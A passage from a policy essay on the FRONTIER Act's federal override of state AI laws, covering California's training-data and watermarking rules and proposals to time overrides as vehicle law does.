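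The draft's own sponsors expected it to go further. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists two other Californian laws it would affect. One makes developers of any size publish a summary of their training data, and the draft would replace it with reporting by frontier developers only. The other requires larger AI companies to watermark generated images, sound and video, and the draft would partly replace this binding rule with voluntary standards.

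The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It left in place state laws on deployers, users and children. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still called its override of state safeguards controversial.

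Bullock would accept a federal override of state law if each federal duty replaced a state duty of the same kind. This is close to how vehicle law works, and it seems the best compromise. Uniformity matters most when rules conflict. If one state required developers to keep users' conversations for two years and another required them to delete the same conversations after 30 days, no developer could obey both. A state rule that requires an extra report only adds work, so Congress has less reason to override it.

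Federal vehicle law overrides a state standard only once a federal standard is in effect, but an AI act could cancel state laws months before the new regulator had written any rules. Congress could avoid that gap by delaying each override until the federal rule replacing the state law takes effect. It could also give the override an expiry date. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 was due to lapse at the end of 1906, and Parliament extended it only after a royal commission had examined how it was working.
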